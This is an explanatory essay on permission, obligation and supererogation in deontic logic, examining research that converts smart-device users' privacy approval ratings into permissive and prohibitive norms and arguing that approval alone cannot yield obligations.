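# Why approval of an action does not make it obligatory: permissions and obligations in reasoning from preferences

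## What do approval, permission and obligation mean?

Permission and obligation are two of the statuses that an action can have under a set of rules or a moral outlook. A person may do what is permitted and must do what is obligatory, and someone who leaves an obligatory action undone commits a violation. Approval is something else: a favourable judgement that people pass on an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) has an everyday case in which approval and obligation come apart. Someone borrows a friend's car and has to bring it back by noon. Buying the friend a dinner as well would be a nice gesture, and more or less everyone who hears of it will approve. But nobody thinks the borrower has to do it. A borrower who returns the car on time and goes home has done nothing wrong. (Philosophers call acts like the dinner supererogatory: good to do but not required.)

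Anyone who derives rules from people's judgements will run into cases like this, including researchers who derive norms for devices from users' ratings. Approval of an action, however strong, can show that the action is permitted, but not that it is obligatory. To show that, we also need to know how people judge not acting, who may demand the action, and when someone may leave it undone.

### The statuses and how they hang together

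Deontic logic studies what follows from what among notions such as obligation and permission. It usually starts with obligation and defines the other statuses using the word "not". Here O(a) means "doing a is obligatory" and O(not-a) means "omitting a is obligatory". The other statuses are then as follows.

| Status of a | Definition | May one do a? | May one omit a? | In the car case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
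| Obligatory | O(a) | yes | no | returning the car by noon |
| Prohibited | O(not-a) | no | yes | keeping the car past noon |
| Optional | neither O(a) nor O(not-a) | yes | yes | buying the dinner |
| Permitted | not O(not-a) | yes | open | returning the car, and also buying the dinner |

The scheme is old, with versions in William of Ockham and Leibniz. One could equally start from permission and define an obligatory action as one whose omission is not permitted.

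The last row causes trouble because "you may" often suggests "but you needn't" in ordinary talk, so people take "permitted" to mean "optional". In deontic logic, "permitted" does not mean "optional", because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Suppose that returning the car is obligatory. Obligations do not conflict, so it is not also obligatory to omit returning it. By the definition in the table, returning the car is therefore permitted.

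The middle step is an assumption, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional scheme depends on it. A borrower might promise one person to return a car at noon and promise another person not to. If both promises bind, returning the car is both obligatory and prohibited, so it is obligatory without being permitted. Some logicians build systems that allow such conflicts, but the scheme in the table rules them out.

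A possible version of the day is acceptable if everything obligatory gets done in it. An action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable version, permitted if it happens in at least one, and prohibited if it happens in none. The car is back by noon in every acceptable version, so returning it by then is obligatory. The dinner happens in some acceptable versions but not others, so it is permitted but not obligatory. As long as there is at least one acceptable version, every obligatory action is also permitted, but a permitted action need not be obligatory.

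Writers have regularly glossed "optional" as "a matter of indifference", a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects. The label doesn't fit the dinner example, where buying dinner and not buying it are both permitted but hardly anyone would call them equally good.

Here, "not-a" means omitting a, that is, not doing a when one could have. A bystander who cannot swim doesn't omit to swim out to a drowning man. In his Gifford Lectures, *Norm and Action*, Georg Henrik von Wright, the central figure in the rise of modern deontic logic, distinguished acting from being able to act, which let him treat forbearance as a distinct way of not acting. Some logicians use a stricter sense, in which the agent must see to it that she does not act. The choice affects what a prohibition requires. If prohibiting smoking means obliging people to refrain in the strict sense, it is unclear whether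 someone who never thought of smoking has complied. The broader sense avoids that problem and also covers the borrower who forgets about the car.

### Norms, and two ways of being permitted

An action gets its status from norms, which are rules that permit, prohibit or oblige it in a context, meaning the circumstances in which someone judges it. In *The Analysis of Norms*, from the Gifford Lectures, von Wright divided a norm into a character (ought, may or must not), a content (the act or forbearance in question) and a condition of application. A change in the condition can make a prohibited action obligatory. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre and Tan, 2013) gives an example from housing regulations for cottages: normally there should be no fence around a cottage, but if the cottage stands next to a cliff, there should be a white one.

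A normative system is a set of norms that regulate what some agents may, must and must not do. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, describe each norm as connecting a condition with an action's status as permitted, obligatory or forbidden. The action has that status when the condition holds and no conflicting norm prevents it.

A system of norms can permit an action in two ways. An action is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it, and strongly permitted if some norm expressly allows it. Unless its norms conflict, a system that expressly allows an action does not also prohibit it, so strong permission implies weak permission. The converse does not hold, because the lawmaker may never have considered the action. An action can also be weakly permitted because two norms conflict and neither prevails. *Computing Strong and Weak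 Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park where one rule prohibits vehicles from entering and another obliges them to enter in an emergency. If nobody knows which rule is stronger, a cautious reasoner will infer neither the prohibition nor the obligation. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, though no rule expressly allows either.

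Governatori and colleagues use a traffic example to show what goes wrong when a programmer encodes a permission as an obligation. A code prohibits U-turns at traffic lights, except where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. Suppose the programmer encodes the sign as an obligation to turn, so that it can counter the prohibition. If this rule prevails, every driver who reaches such a light *must* make a U-turn, although the sign was only meant to allow it. The programmer needs a rule that blocks the prohibition without requiring a U-turn. Governatori and colleagues offer two devices for this. One is a "defeater", a rule that can prevent a conclusion but cannot support one. The other is a separate type of rule that has a permission as its conclusion.

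A permission to omit an action can cancel an obligation to do it, but a permission to do the action cannot. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule obliges a customer who has placed an order to pay, and a second rule cancels that obligation by permitting the customer not to pay if the vendor already owes them the same amount. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, build this into a definition under which an action is obligatory if the obligation-imposing norms yield it and there is no strong permission to the contrary.

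Not everyone accepts strong permission as a separate notion. Von Wright thought it debatable whether "may" is just the absence of "must not", and he kept a separate symbol for permission to leave the question open. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, read him as denying that "may" is just the absence of "must not", and disagreed. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, reviewed Ross's objections to the idea of a permissive norm, found the published replies unsatisfactory, and concluded that the distinction between weak and strong permission should be abandoned unless someone offers better reasons for it. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) addresses two worries, that permission reduces to obligation and that the logician's symbol conveys less than a full permission between people.

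Governatori and colleagues make the best case for distinguishing two notions of permission, and it is a practical one. Some permissions only make sense as exceptions to an existing prohibition, while others exist because there is no prohibition, and the two are hard to tell apart in a logic with a single notion of permission. That seems right for anyone who has to write the rules down. But the distinction matters little for the step from approval to obligation, because on either notion, knowing that an action is permitted does not settle whether one may also omit it.

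### When no norm covers the action

Real normative systems have gaps. Before any law dealt with the matter, it may well have been undecided whether a website could store a visitor's search data, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The definitions in the table leave no room for such a case, since on those definitions every action is obligatory, optional or prohibited. In practice someone has to choose a default rule, which settles the status of an action that no norm covers. There are two candidates, and they are opposites:

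- What is not prohibited is permitted.
- What is not permitted is prohibited.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use "Permissive Closure" for presuming that an action is permitted and "Prohibitive Closure" for presuming that it is prohibited. They think the choice depends on the situation. Presuming permission is reasonable for walking or sitting down, but presuming prohibition is more reasonable for sensitive acts such as passing on a user's information.

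The choice of default determines whether an explicit permission makes any difference. In the running example, an AI agent holds Karli's medical information, and she tells it, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." If the agent treats everything as prohibited until she permits it, it may now tell her husband about the prescriptions, but everything else in her records stays off limits. If the agent instead treats everything as permitted until she prohibits it, and she has prohibited nothing, it was already allowed to tell her husband, or even her employer. Her sentence then turns a weak permission into a strong one without changing what the agent may do. Under this default, her permission makes a difference only if she has earlier said something like "Do not share my medical records", because it then creates an exception to that prohibition.

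In none of these versions does the agent have to tell her husband anything.

A permission that makes no difference today might still protect the action against a later prohibition, and Governatori and colleagues count this among the reasons for having strong permissions. Whether the protection holds depends on how the system settles conflicts. Under the rules of Olson and colleagues, if Karli later forbids all sharing of her medical records, the new, broader prohibition defeats the old permission.

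The prohibitive default has to apply only to acts, leaving people free to do nothing. If it also applied to omissions, then both doing and omitting an action that no norm mentions would be prohibited, because no norm permits either. This problem does not arise in the system of Olson and colleagues, because their norms regulate only behaviours described positively, as acts. The user's silence about an action therefore never obliges the agent to do it.

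### Approval ratings and preference rankings

Judgements about actions come in two forms, and the word "preference" gets used for both.

An approval rating is a score for one action in one context, from full disapproval to full approval. The person who gives it does not compare the action with its alternatives. For example, someone might rate buying dinner nine out of ten. A preference ranking orders all the available options from better to worse. Someone might rank returning the car and buying dinner first, just returning the car second, and keeping it until the evening third.

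A ranking and a single rating each leave out something the other contains. A ranking doesn't show where approval begins. If the car has broken down and the borrower can only choose how late to be, one option still ranks highest, even though the friend may disapprove of all of them. A single rating shows how much someone likes the dinner, but not how the dinner compares with washing the car or doing nothing. To get a ranking from ratings, someone has to rate every option on the same scale, and options with equal scores are tied.

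Both also differ in kind from the statuses that norms confer, because ratings come in degrees. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) describe whether someone has observed or violated a norm as a binary matter. The borrower either brought the car back by noon or did not, and no approval score is itself a violation.

Logicians who base obligations on judgements of better and worse have mostly worked with orderings. Van der Torre and Tan order whole situations by how ideal they are. They test whether there ought to be a fence by comparing the normal situations with a fence to the normal situations without one, and seeing which group contains the better ones. This comparison takes into account what happens if the fence is omitted. In contrast, rating only the dinner involves no judgement about a borrower who drives the car back, says thank you and goes home.

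## How have systems turned user preferences into norms, and why do they stop at permission?

Researchers who work on smart speakers have had to decide what to do with ratings like the one for the dinner. A voice assistant can pass a user's contacts, shopping history or voice recordings to many recipients. Users have opinions about which of these transfers are all right, but few enter those opinions in a settings menu, and when a device interrupts them with a question, many give whatever answer makes it go away. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, cite a finding that people ignored cookie banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. They also imagine someone in a hurry who asks an assistant about the weather. The weather app first requests access to the user's contacts so it can advertise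 itself to them, and the user agrees without wanting to.

They get around this with collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend products. A program finds people who agree with a user on the questions both have answered, and uses those people's other answers to predict the ones the user hasn't given. The device then converts the predicted approval rating into a norm and follows it. Marc Serramia, Natalia Criado and Michael Luck developed this idea over three papers, one of them with William Seymour, and changed what they derive from strong approval along the way.

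### A proposal to oblige the device

At a conference in 2022, Serramia and colleagues proposed that strong disapproval of an action should lead to a prohibition and strong approval to an obligation, while a rating close to neutral should produce no norm. As safeguards, they added that the device should adopt a norm only if confidence in the guess is high enough, and that in sensitive contexts it may do better to ask the user.

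They justify the rule by saying that a user's preferences strictly determine how the device should act. In their example, a user sets an assistant to share no data, so the assistant should share none. Because the user disapproves of sharing, this example supports only the half of the rule about prohibitions. They give no example of an action that the device must perform because the user approves of it.

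It is hard to justify a rule that turns a user's top rating into an obligation. Suppose a user gives the top rating to sharing her playlists with her partner. Under the proposed rule, her assistant would have to send him the playlists, even if neither had asked for it. Most people who say they are fine with sharing something do not mean that it must be shared.

### Two thresholds and a gap between them

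The next paper, *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), no longer includes obligations. It has only two kinds of norm, Per(x), which permits x, and Prh(x), which prohibits it. The x can be a bare action or an action in a context, such as "share if the user is notified". Serramia, Seymour and colleagues don't discuss obligations, and say only that they want a very simple definition of a norm because a more complex one would require knowledge about each domain in which people use the method.

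A rating in this system is a number from −1 to 1, where −1 means that the user totally disapproves of an item, 0 means that she is neutral, and 1 means that she totally approves. To fill in a user's missing rating, the program first measures how far she is from other users by adding up the differences between their ratings on the items both have rated. It then averages the closest users' ratings for the item she hasn't rated.

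In the running example, the program has user 1's rating for sharing data with the voice assistant's manufacturer (−1) but not for sharing it with developers of third-party skills (add-on apps). User 2 also rated the manufacturer −1, so the distance from user 1 is 0. User 3 rated it 1, so the distance is 2. Only user 2 is close enough to count, and user 2 rated the skill developers −1, so the program predicts −1 for user 1 as well.

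Two thresholds then turn the rating into a norm. With the thresholds at −0.25 and 0.25, which Serramia and colleagues use as an example, the rule is as follows:

- at −0.25 or below, the action is prohibited;
- between −0.25 and 0.25, there is no norm;
- at 0.25 or above, the action is permitted.

Approval of 0.25 therefore leads to the same permission as the maximum of 1. A programmer could easily add a third threshold, say at 0.9, above which the action becomes obligatory, but would need a reason to think that enough approval creates an obligation.

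No norm covers the actions that fall into the gap in the middle, which raises the question of defaults from the previous section. Serramia and colleagues use other methods for these actions, such as asking the user for consent, rather than presuming that they are permitted or prohibited. Asking makes sense when a device's owner is within earshot, and the device only has to ask where the prediction is unclear, which keeps the number of questions down.

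Fixed thresholds work badly when the predictions are unreliable, because a small error near the threshold flips the outcome. For such cases, the paper uses thresholds that depend on a confidence value c, from 0 to 1, which falls when the similar users are less similar to the target user or disagree among themselves. The prohibition threshold is −1 + c/3 and the permission threshold is 1 − 2c/3. When c is 0, the thresholds are −1 and 1, so almost nothing gets a norm. When c is 1, they are about −0.67 and 0.33.

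These formulas produce permissions more readily than prohibitions, and Serramia and colleagues don't explain why. Even with full confidence, a predicted rating of 0.5 produces a permission, while a rating of −0.5 produces no norm. For privacy one would expect the opposite, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend moving the prohibition threshold closer to 0 in sensitive contexts. If a device asks for consent whenever it lacks a norm, the user only has to answer some extra questions. If it acts whenever no norm prohibits the action, it will share data against the user's moderately strong wishes.

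### What the survey asked

Serramia and colleagues tested the predictions on a large set of ratings from *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, a 2021 survey by Abdi, Zhan and colleagues. The survey is based on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of the context. A flow has a sender, a subject, a type of information, a recipient and the conditions of the transfer. Abdi and colleagues kept the sender and the subject fixed and varied the rest. They wrote 120 scenarios for 15 types of data, from weather updates to bank details, with recipients such as partners, neighbours, skill providers, advertising agencies and the police.

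In one scenario, the participant plays music through a voice assistant. The question begins, "How acceptable is it for your frequently played music to be shared", and the participant rates each listed recipient from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). In another, the participant orders a ride and judges whether the assistant may give the ride service their home address so that the driver knows where to go.

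Both questions measure how acceptable it is to share the data, but not whether it would be wrong to withhold it. The two cases probably differ a lot in that respect, even when the survey records a 5 for both. Someone who has ordered a car would presumably be annoyed if the assistant withheld the address and no car came, while someone asked about sharing her playlists with her partner may not care at all if he never sees them.

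Abdi and colleagues found that the recipient mattered most. Sharing with a partner was far more acceptable than sharing with neighbours or visitors, and advertising agencies were the least acceptable recipients among the companies and authorities. Sharing was also more acceptable when the scenario gave a purpose for the transfer. From the answers, they extracted 17 general rules that manufacturers could use as default settings. Sixteen of the rules end in "Unacceptable". For example, sharing banking data is unacceptable whoever receives it. The only positive rule, that sharing with a partner is acceptable, held in about 71% of the relevant cases.

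The partner rule is a good test for the 2022 proposal. It is a reasonable default as a permission, at least if users can switch it off (Abdi and colleagues note that partners sometimes use smart devices to spy on or abuse people). If it were an obligation, the assistant would have to report the user's whereabouts to her partner even when nobody wanted to know.

### How good were the predictions?

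The dataset that Serramia and colleagues used covers 825 questions and 1,737 participants, one fewer than Abdi and colleagues report. Each participant saw a random selection of the questions and answered 170 on average.

Serramia and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the participants as test cases and hid a fifth of each one's answers, about 35. They measured similarity on another 40% of the answers, then predicted each hidden answer from at least five of the most similar participants who had answered that question. They compared these predictions with two baselines, the average answer of everyone in the survey and a random guess. They also ran harder tests with participants whose answers varied a lot, since someone who answers 1 to everything is easy to predict.

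The table gives the mean distance between the predicted and the real answer.

| Participants tested | Prediction from similar users | Average answer of all participants | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Only people with varied answers | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| The 100 people with the most varied answers | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.88 |

The distances seem to be in points on the five-point scale, since two random picks from such a scale differ by 1.6 points on average. Predictions based on similar users had around 40% less error than the survey averages. They also captured minority views. For instance, participants on average disliked sharing video call data with the assistant's provider even if they could delete it (2.44 out of 5), but the program often correctly predicted that a particular person would be in favour.

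An average error of 0.6 on a five-point scale corresponds to 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1. An error of that size is enough to move a neutral user past the threshold of 0.25 and give her device a permission she never intended, but it is usually not enough to turn clear approval into clear disapproval. Most predictions were within a quarter of a point of the real answer on the five-point scale, while a small number missed by more than a point.

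The confidence measure helped to tell these apart. In the main test, its rank correlation with the error was −0.67, so predictions with higher confidence tended to be closer to the truth. This figure somewhat overstates how well the measure works, because Serramia and colleagues chose the weights in the confidence formula to make the correlation as strong as possible. With the best weights for the main test, the formula depended only on the disagreement among the similar users, not on the distance between users.

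They then asked people to rate the norms themselves. They recruited 50 participants, of whom 47 passed an attention check. Each answered 32 questions and then rated six norms from completely inappropriate to completely appropriate. The program had inferred three of the norms with fixed thresholds, and the other three had the same form but a random outcome. Participants rated the inferred norms as more appropriate, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The average rating of the inferred norms closed 24% of the gap between the average for the random norms and a perfect 5.

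That is a modest gain, though a random choice between permitting and prohibiting is harder to beat than it sounds, since it should suit a person about half the time. The study also tested only predictions clear enough to produce a norm, because Serramia and colleagues drew another question whenever the program found none.

The participants judged whether each norm was appropriate, and the norms only permitted or prohibited things, so none of the results bears on whether a device must do what its user approves of. A participant can find it appropriate that her assistant *may* share her playlists without having any view on an assistant that doesn't share them.

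### A norm for Anna, Ben and Claire

The prediction method assumes one user per device, but a smart speaker in a family kitchen or a meeting room has several. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) look for norms on which all the users of a device agree. To do this, they simplify the ratings to 1 if a user finds an action appropriate in a context, −1 if the user finds it inappropriate, and 0 if the user's view is unknown. In the prediction study, 0 meant that the user was neutral.

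In one example, three co-workers meet in a room with a smart assistant that can share data. Anna approves of sharing files but disapproves of sharing voice recordings. Ben approves of sharing files. Claire approves of sharing if she gets a notification. The program must check whether there is a context in which all three approve.

Some contexts include others. Voice recordings are a kind of file, for example, so "files" is the more general context. If a user approves of sharing in a general context, the program assumes that she also approves in the more specific ones, unless she has said otherwise. Ben's approval of sharing files therefore extends to voice recordings, but Anna's doesn't because she has ruled them out.

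Anna approves of sharing files but disapproves of sharing voice recordings, which is a contradiction if taken literally. She evidently means that she approves of sharing every other kind of file, so the program creates a new context, "files other than voice recordings", records her approval there, and deletes her approval for files in general. Ben's approval also extends to the new context.

The program now looks for a combination of contexts such that each user approves of at least one of them. If all the contexts in the combination hold at once, everyone approves. Anna can only be won over by "files other than voice recordings", and that also takes care of Ben. Claire needs "notified". The combination of the two covers all three people, and a second search finds no other. The result is this norm:

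⟨files ∧ ¬voice recordings ∧ notified, Per(share)⟩

In words, if the data is a file other than a voice recording and the users get a notification, the assistant *may* share it.

The consensus method produces no norm for voice recordings, because it leaves a matter unregulated when users disagree. Anna objects to sharing them and Ben, by extension, does not. Whether the assistant may share Anna's recording then depends on the default rule. If everything not prohibited is permitted, it may share the recording despite her explicit objection. The method therefore needs a cautious default to protect a lone objector.

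The method can also produce prohibitions, by running the same search on disapproval. It does not produce obligations, and this time Serramia and colleagues explain why in a footnote to their definition of a norm. The preferences they consider only show whether actions are appropriate, which is "not enough to discern whether they should be obliged or not".

The footnote is one sentence long and contradicts what the same three researchers had proposed in 2022, which they don't mention. It is right about the example. Anna has told the assistant that sharing files is fine. She has not told it whether she would mind if the minutes of the meeting never left the room, and nothing in Ben's or Claire's answers fills that in. (The footnote does not say why disapproval should be enough for a prohibition, which is a separate problem.)

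Users' views on not sharing are missing because nobody asked for them. Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle. Serramia and colleagues ran their method on 4,200 artificial problems, each with 100 contexts and five users, and finding a single consensus took about 0.04 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

### The robot that never plays music

The same paper opens with a care robot in the common room of a nursing home, where some residents like music and others prefer silence so they can do something else. Serramia and colleagues imagine the robot receiving people's preferences as they approach, perhaps from their phones via Bluetooth, then immediately working out the consensus and acting on it.

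Here is what the consensus norms achieve, depending on who is in the room.

| Residents in the room | Norm | If the robot plays music | If the robot stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All like music | permission to play | it complies | it complies |
| All prefer silence | prohibition on playing | it violates the norm | it complies |
| Some of each | none | depends on the default rule | it complies |

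An agent that does nothing cannot violate norms that only permit or prohibit acts. A robot under such norms complies in every case if it never plays music, even in a room full of music lovers whose preferences it knows completely.

So the norms can stop the robot from annoying people who want silence, but they cannot make it play music for people who want it. To do that, the robot needs something else, such as a resident's command, a daily programme or a goal built in by its designers. The norms then filter what the robot would otherwise do.

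In privacy, users mainly need protection against data transfers they dislike, and a filter that prohibits those transfers provides it. Companies rarely need a push to collect data, and the transfers users do want usually follow from a request, such as sending a home address with an order for a ride. The restriction to permissions is a bigger problem in care, where much of the harm can come from what a robot fails to do. It may not matter much if a robot leaves the music off, but a robot that is only permitted to call a nurse when a resident falls is much worse than one that is required to.

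Parts of the paper make the norms sound more restrictive than they are. Serramia and colleagues want their norms to be "maximally regulatory", and explain that they want to "restrict the freedom of action of agents as much as possible". But a permission doesn't restrict anyone's freedom of action. The norm for Anna, Ben and Claire neither prohibits nor requires anything, and if it affects the assistant's freedom at all, it increases it.

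Their formal definition is weaker than the explanation. It requires only that whenever all users agree about an action in a context, some norm covers that case. The requirement is sensible, and the method meets it. "Maximal coverage" would have been a better name, since the only norms that restrict anything are the prohibitions.

They make a similar slip when they introduce the parts of a norm. They describe the deontic operator, which gives the action's status, as stating whether the action "should or should not be performed". That fits obligations and prohibitions, but the two operators they then define are prohibition and permission, and permission to share files doesn't mean the assistant should share them. The footnote deserves more weight than either phrase because it is the only place in the paper where they address obligations directly. Still, a programmer who relied on the phrase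 and skipped the footnote could easily build the assistant that sends out playlists unasked.

### Obligations that someone has to write

This group seems not to have published a follow-up in 2025 or 2026 that derives obligations from approval ratings, though one may exist. The publication list of IIIA-CSIC, an artificial intelligence research institute in Spain, includes a 2025 paper by Víctor Abia Alonso, Serramia and Eduardo Alonso, *Finding Our Moral Values*, but it is about combining the value systems of different people. The survey researchers do not seem to have moved on to omissions either. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues, including Abdi, gave smart home scenarios to 761 people in the United States to compare the views of device owners and bystanders, and again collected judgements of acceptability.

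Other systems do handle obligations, but a person has to decide on them and write them down. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes one example, *AOPL*, a language for writing policies for autonomous agents. A policy author writes "permitted(e) if cond" to allow an action e under some condition, "obl(e) if cond" to require it, and "obl(¬e)" to require the agent to refrain from e. The language has no rule that turns a permission into an obligation.

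Olson and colleagues' agent also learns its obligations from what people tell it. Their proofs about conflicting norms show how easy it is to miss the difference between allowing and requiring. If Karli has banned the agent from sharing her medical records, a later norm that requires it to share her prescriptions creates the same exception to the ban as one that leaves that choice to the agent. Checking only whether the agent is still prohibited from sharing prescriptions would give the same answer in both cases. To find out which norm the agent has, someone would have to look at what happens when it *doesn't* share them.

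## Why does approving of an action not make it obligatory?

Suppose that two women, Ruth and Maria, wear the same health tracker, which can send a relative a summary of the day's heart rate, sleep and steps every evening. On the scale from −1 to 1, both women rate "send my daughter the daily health summary" at 0.9. Ruth doesn't mind if the tracker skips an evening, because her daughter enjoys the summaries but can do without them. Maria lives alone, and her daughter checks the summary each night to see that she is all right, so Maria considers it a failure if the tracker skips an evening.

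### Two users with the same rating

A rule based only on the rating gives Ruth and Maria the same norm, because both gave a rating of 0.9. If the rule turns 0.9 into an obligation, the norm is wrong for Ruth, because her tracker violates it whenever it skips an evening, although she has no complaint. If the rule turns 0.9 into a permission, the norm is wrong for Maria, because her tracker can stay silent for a month without violating it.

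Changing the threshold doesn't help. Under the 2022 proposal of Serramia and colleagues, strong approval obliges the device to act. A programmer could set the threshold at 0.8 or 0.95, and Ruth and Maria would still both be above it or both be below it. A more complicated formula would also fail to separate them if it used only the rating. To treat the women differently, the rule has to take into account how they feel about the evenings when the tracker sends nothing, because that is their only difference.

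Ruth and Maria can give the same answer even though Maria minds more, because the question is how much they approve of sending the summary, and Ruth can approve wholeheartedly of something she could do without. Some people who mind as much as Maria would probably answer 1 instead of 0.9, but Ruth could also answer 1, and the scale has no higher number for Maria to use.

More ratings of the same kind might not reveal how Ruth and Maria differ. They could agree about every action on a long list, from informing their doctors to informing an insurance company, and still disagree about a missing summary. The list would have to include omissions to reveal that disagreement.

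High approval could be evidence that a user considers an action obligatory, and a designer could use it if they knew how often the two go together. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 people who rate the summary at 0.9 regard a missing one as a failure. Obliging the tracker to send the summary then gives 70 people the wrong norm, while merely permitting it does so for 30. If the proportions were reversed, the obligation would be the better bet. But the designer can't work out the proportions from the ratings. Somebody would have to ask people about not sending the summary, and the result would still be a guess about Maria, not something that follows from her answer.

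### Jazz and Bach

The inference from approval to obligation also fails for a single user. A man rates both jazz and Bach at 0.9 for his kitchen speaker, which can play only one thing at a time. If approval implied obligation, the speaker would be obliged to play each of them. Playing either one would violate one obligation, and playing neither would violate two. If he liked fifty albums equally well, playing any one of them would violate 49 obligations, even though he would be happy listening to it.

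In symbols, the rule yields O(jazz) and O(Bach). Playing Bach now involves not playing jazz now. Standard deontic logic assumes that whatever an obligatory action necessarily involves is also obligatory, so O(Bach) yields O(not-jazz). The speaker therefore must not play jazz, even though its owner rates it at 0.9 and has never objected to it. Permissions don't cause this problem, because being permitted to play jazz and permitted to play Bach doesn't imply being permitted to play both at once.

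Logicians who accept conflicting obligations won't object to a conflict as such, and they can cite the borrower who made two incompatible promises about a car. But that borrower lets somebody down whatever he does, and owes them at least an explanation. If jazz had been obligatory, something would have gone wrong when the man in the kitchen heard Bach, but nobody let him down.

A better reply is that the two ratings together create one obligation, to play either jazz or Bach. The speaker can fulfil it by playing either one, so each on its own is merely permitted. Many ordinary obligations have this form. A guest who has to bring either wine or dessert to a dinner does nothing wrong by bringing only wine.

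However, an obligation to play jazz or Bach rules out silence, and the man hasn't rated silence. At least two kinds of listener fit the ratings he gave:

| Listener | Jazz | Bach | Silence | What the speaker must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants music while he cooks | 0.9 | 0.9 | unacceptable | play one of the two |
| Likes music but is just as happy without it | 0.9 | 0.9 | acceptable | nothing |

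The second kind of listener is plausible, since a resident who wants silence from the care robot of Serramia and colleagues may well be fond of jazz. A speaker that has only the ratings for jazz and Bach can't tell the two listeners apart. The reply therefore removes the conflict but has the same problem as the rule for Ruth and Maria, with "jazz or Bach" in place of the summary. Obliging the speaker to play whatever has the highest rating wouldn't help either, because the resulting ranking would have a tie at the top and still leave out silence.

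### Saints and heroes

Music and health summaries are matters of personal preference. With moral approval the inference looks more tempting, since it sounds odd to call an action morally good and add that nobody has to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the modern debate about this began in 1958 with J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes". Urmson attacked the traditional division of actions into duties, wrongs and indifferent actions. Roderick Chisholm later put the division in general terms:

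- actions that are good to do and bad not to do;
- actions that are neither good to do nor bad not to do;
- actions that are bad to do and good not to do.

Urmson held that some actions are good to do but not bad not to do, so they fit none of the three categories. In his best-known case, soldiers are practising with live hand grenades when one drops his. Another soldier throws himself on it and dies, saving the rest of the squad. According to Archer's *Heroic Supererogation*, Urmson denied that this was a duty because nobody could reasonably have demanded it of the soldier, and nobody could have blamed him if he hadn't done it. Urmson's example of a saint is a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city.

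Not all heroism goes beyond duty. A doctor who stays with his patients when plague breaks out in his own city, although most doctors would flee, is a hero by Urmson's standards, but he is also doing his duty.

If Urmson is right about even one of his cases, moral approval doesn't entail obligation. Some philosophers deny that he is right about any of them. *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, an early reply by Chopra, called the old three-way division defensible and complained that Urmson had made it look less plausible than it needed to be. The main argument against supererogatory acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "good-ought tie-up", goes roughly like this:

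1. If an action is good, there is a reason to do it.
2. If it is the best action available, the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons for doing anything else.
3. Someone who acts against the weightier reasons is open to blame.
4. So the best action is always obligatory.

Catholic theology distinguished precepts, which everyone must obey, from counsels of perfection, such as giving all one's possessions to the poor. Luther and Calvin denied that anyone could exceed God's demands, arguing that not even saints meet them. More recently, the philosopher Susan Hale has held that every morally good act is a duty. On her view, a person saving for a pleasant holiday has a duty to give the money to relieve suffering in Africa if someone asks for it.

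The sceptics can also cite what heroes say about their own actions. John Weidner, who helped Jewish people escape from the Nazis, denied having done anything extraordinarily good. "I did my duty," he said. "That is all." Many heroes talk this way. Archer explains that Hale and Stephen Finlay think we should believe them, because people who act so well are likely to have better moral judgement than onlookers.

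The argument that comes closest to inferring obligation from approval is in Pybus's *'Saints and Heroes'*, a 1982 article that shares its title with Urmson's essay. Pybus argues that if we sincerely praise the soldier on moral grounds, we are committed to thinking that people, ourselves included, ought to be like him. She thinks someone who calls self-sacrifice the supreme moral ideal but sees no reason why anyone should pursue it is confused. She doesn't think we must go around demanding heroism, but most of us don't go around demanding honesty either, and we still think it obligatory.

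The usual answer is that "ought" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "You ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition" with "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting". The first is a recommendation, so a person who stays at home has done nothing wrong, while the second states an obligation. The fact that an action is good, or even the best one available, supports a recommendation, but an obligation also requires a reason that ties the action to a particular person. Even if somebody ought to bring medical help to the plague city, there may be no particular doctor who must go.

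Step 3 assumes that acting against a recommendation is as blameworthy as breaking a prescription, and the sceptics need an argument for that. Their opponents have to explain why prescriptions do not always require the best action. The most popular explanation is that there is a limit to how much morality can require people to sacrifice. Joseph Raz has a more technical version, in which people are sometimes permitted to set aside the balance of reasons, for instance to protect their freedom to pursue their own goals. Jonathan Dancy objects that this assumes a difference between what is good and what we ought to do, which is what it was supposed to establish.

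We can also explain what heroes say without agreeing that they had a duty. They may be modest. They may identify so closely with their moral goals that they misjudge where duty ends, as Archer and Michael Ridge have suggested. Or they may be talking about their own character. A rescuer who said "I could not sit there doing nothing" may have meant that she wasn't the kind of person who could stay out of it, not that everyone in her position had a duty to help.

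One case is especially hard for the sceptics to explain. Suppose a dangerous medical experiment needs a subject, and it would be wrong to pick anyone, even by lot. If someone volunteers, it is hard to see how she could have been doing her duty, since nobody had the right to assign her the role.

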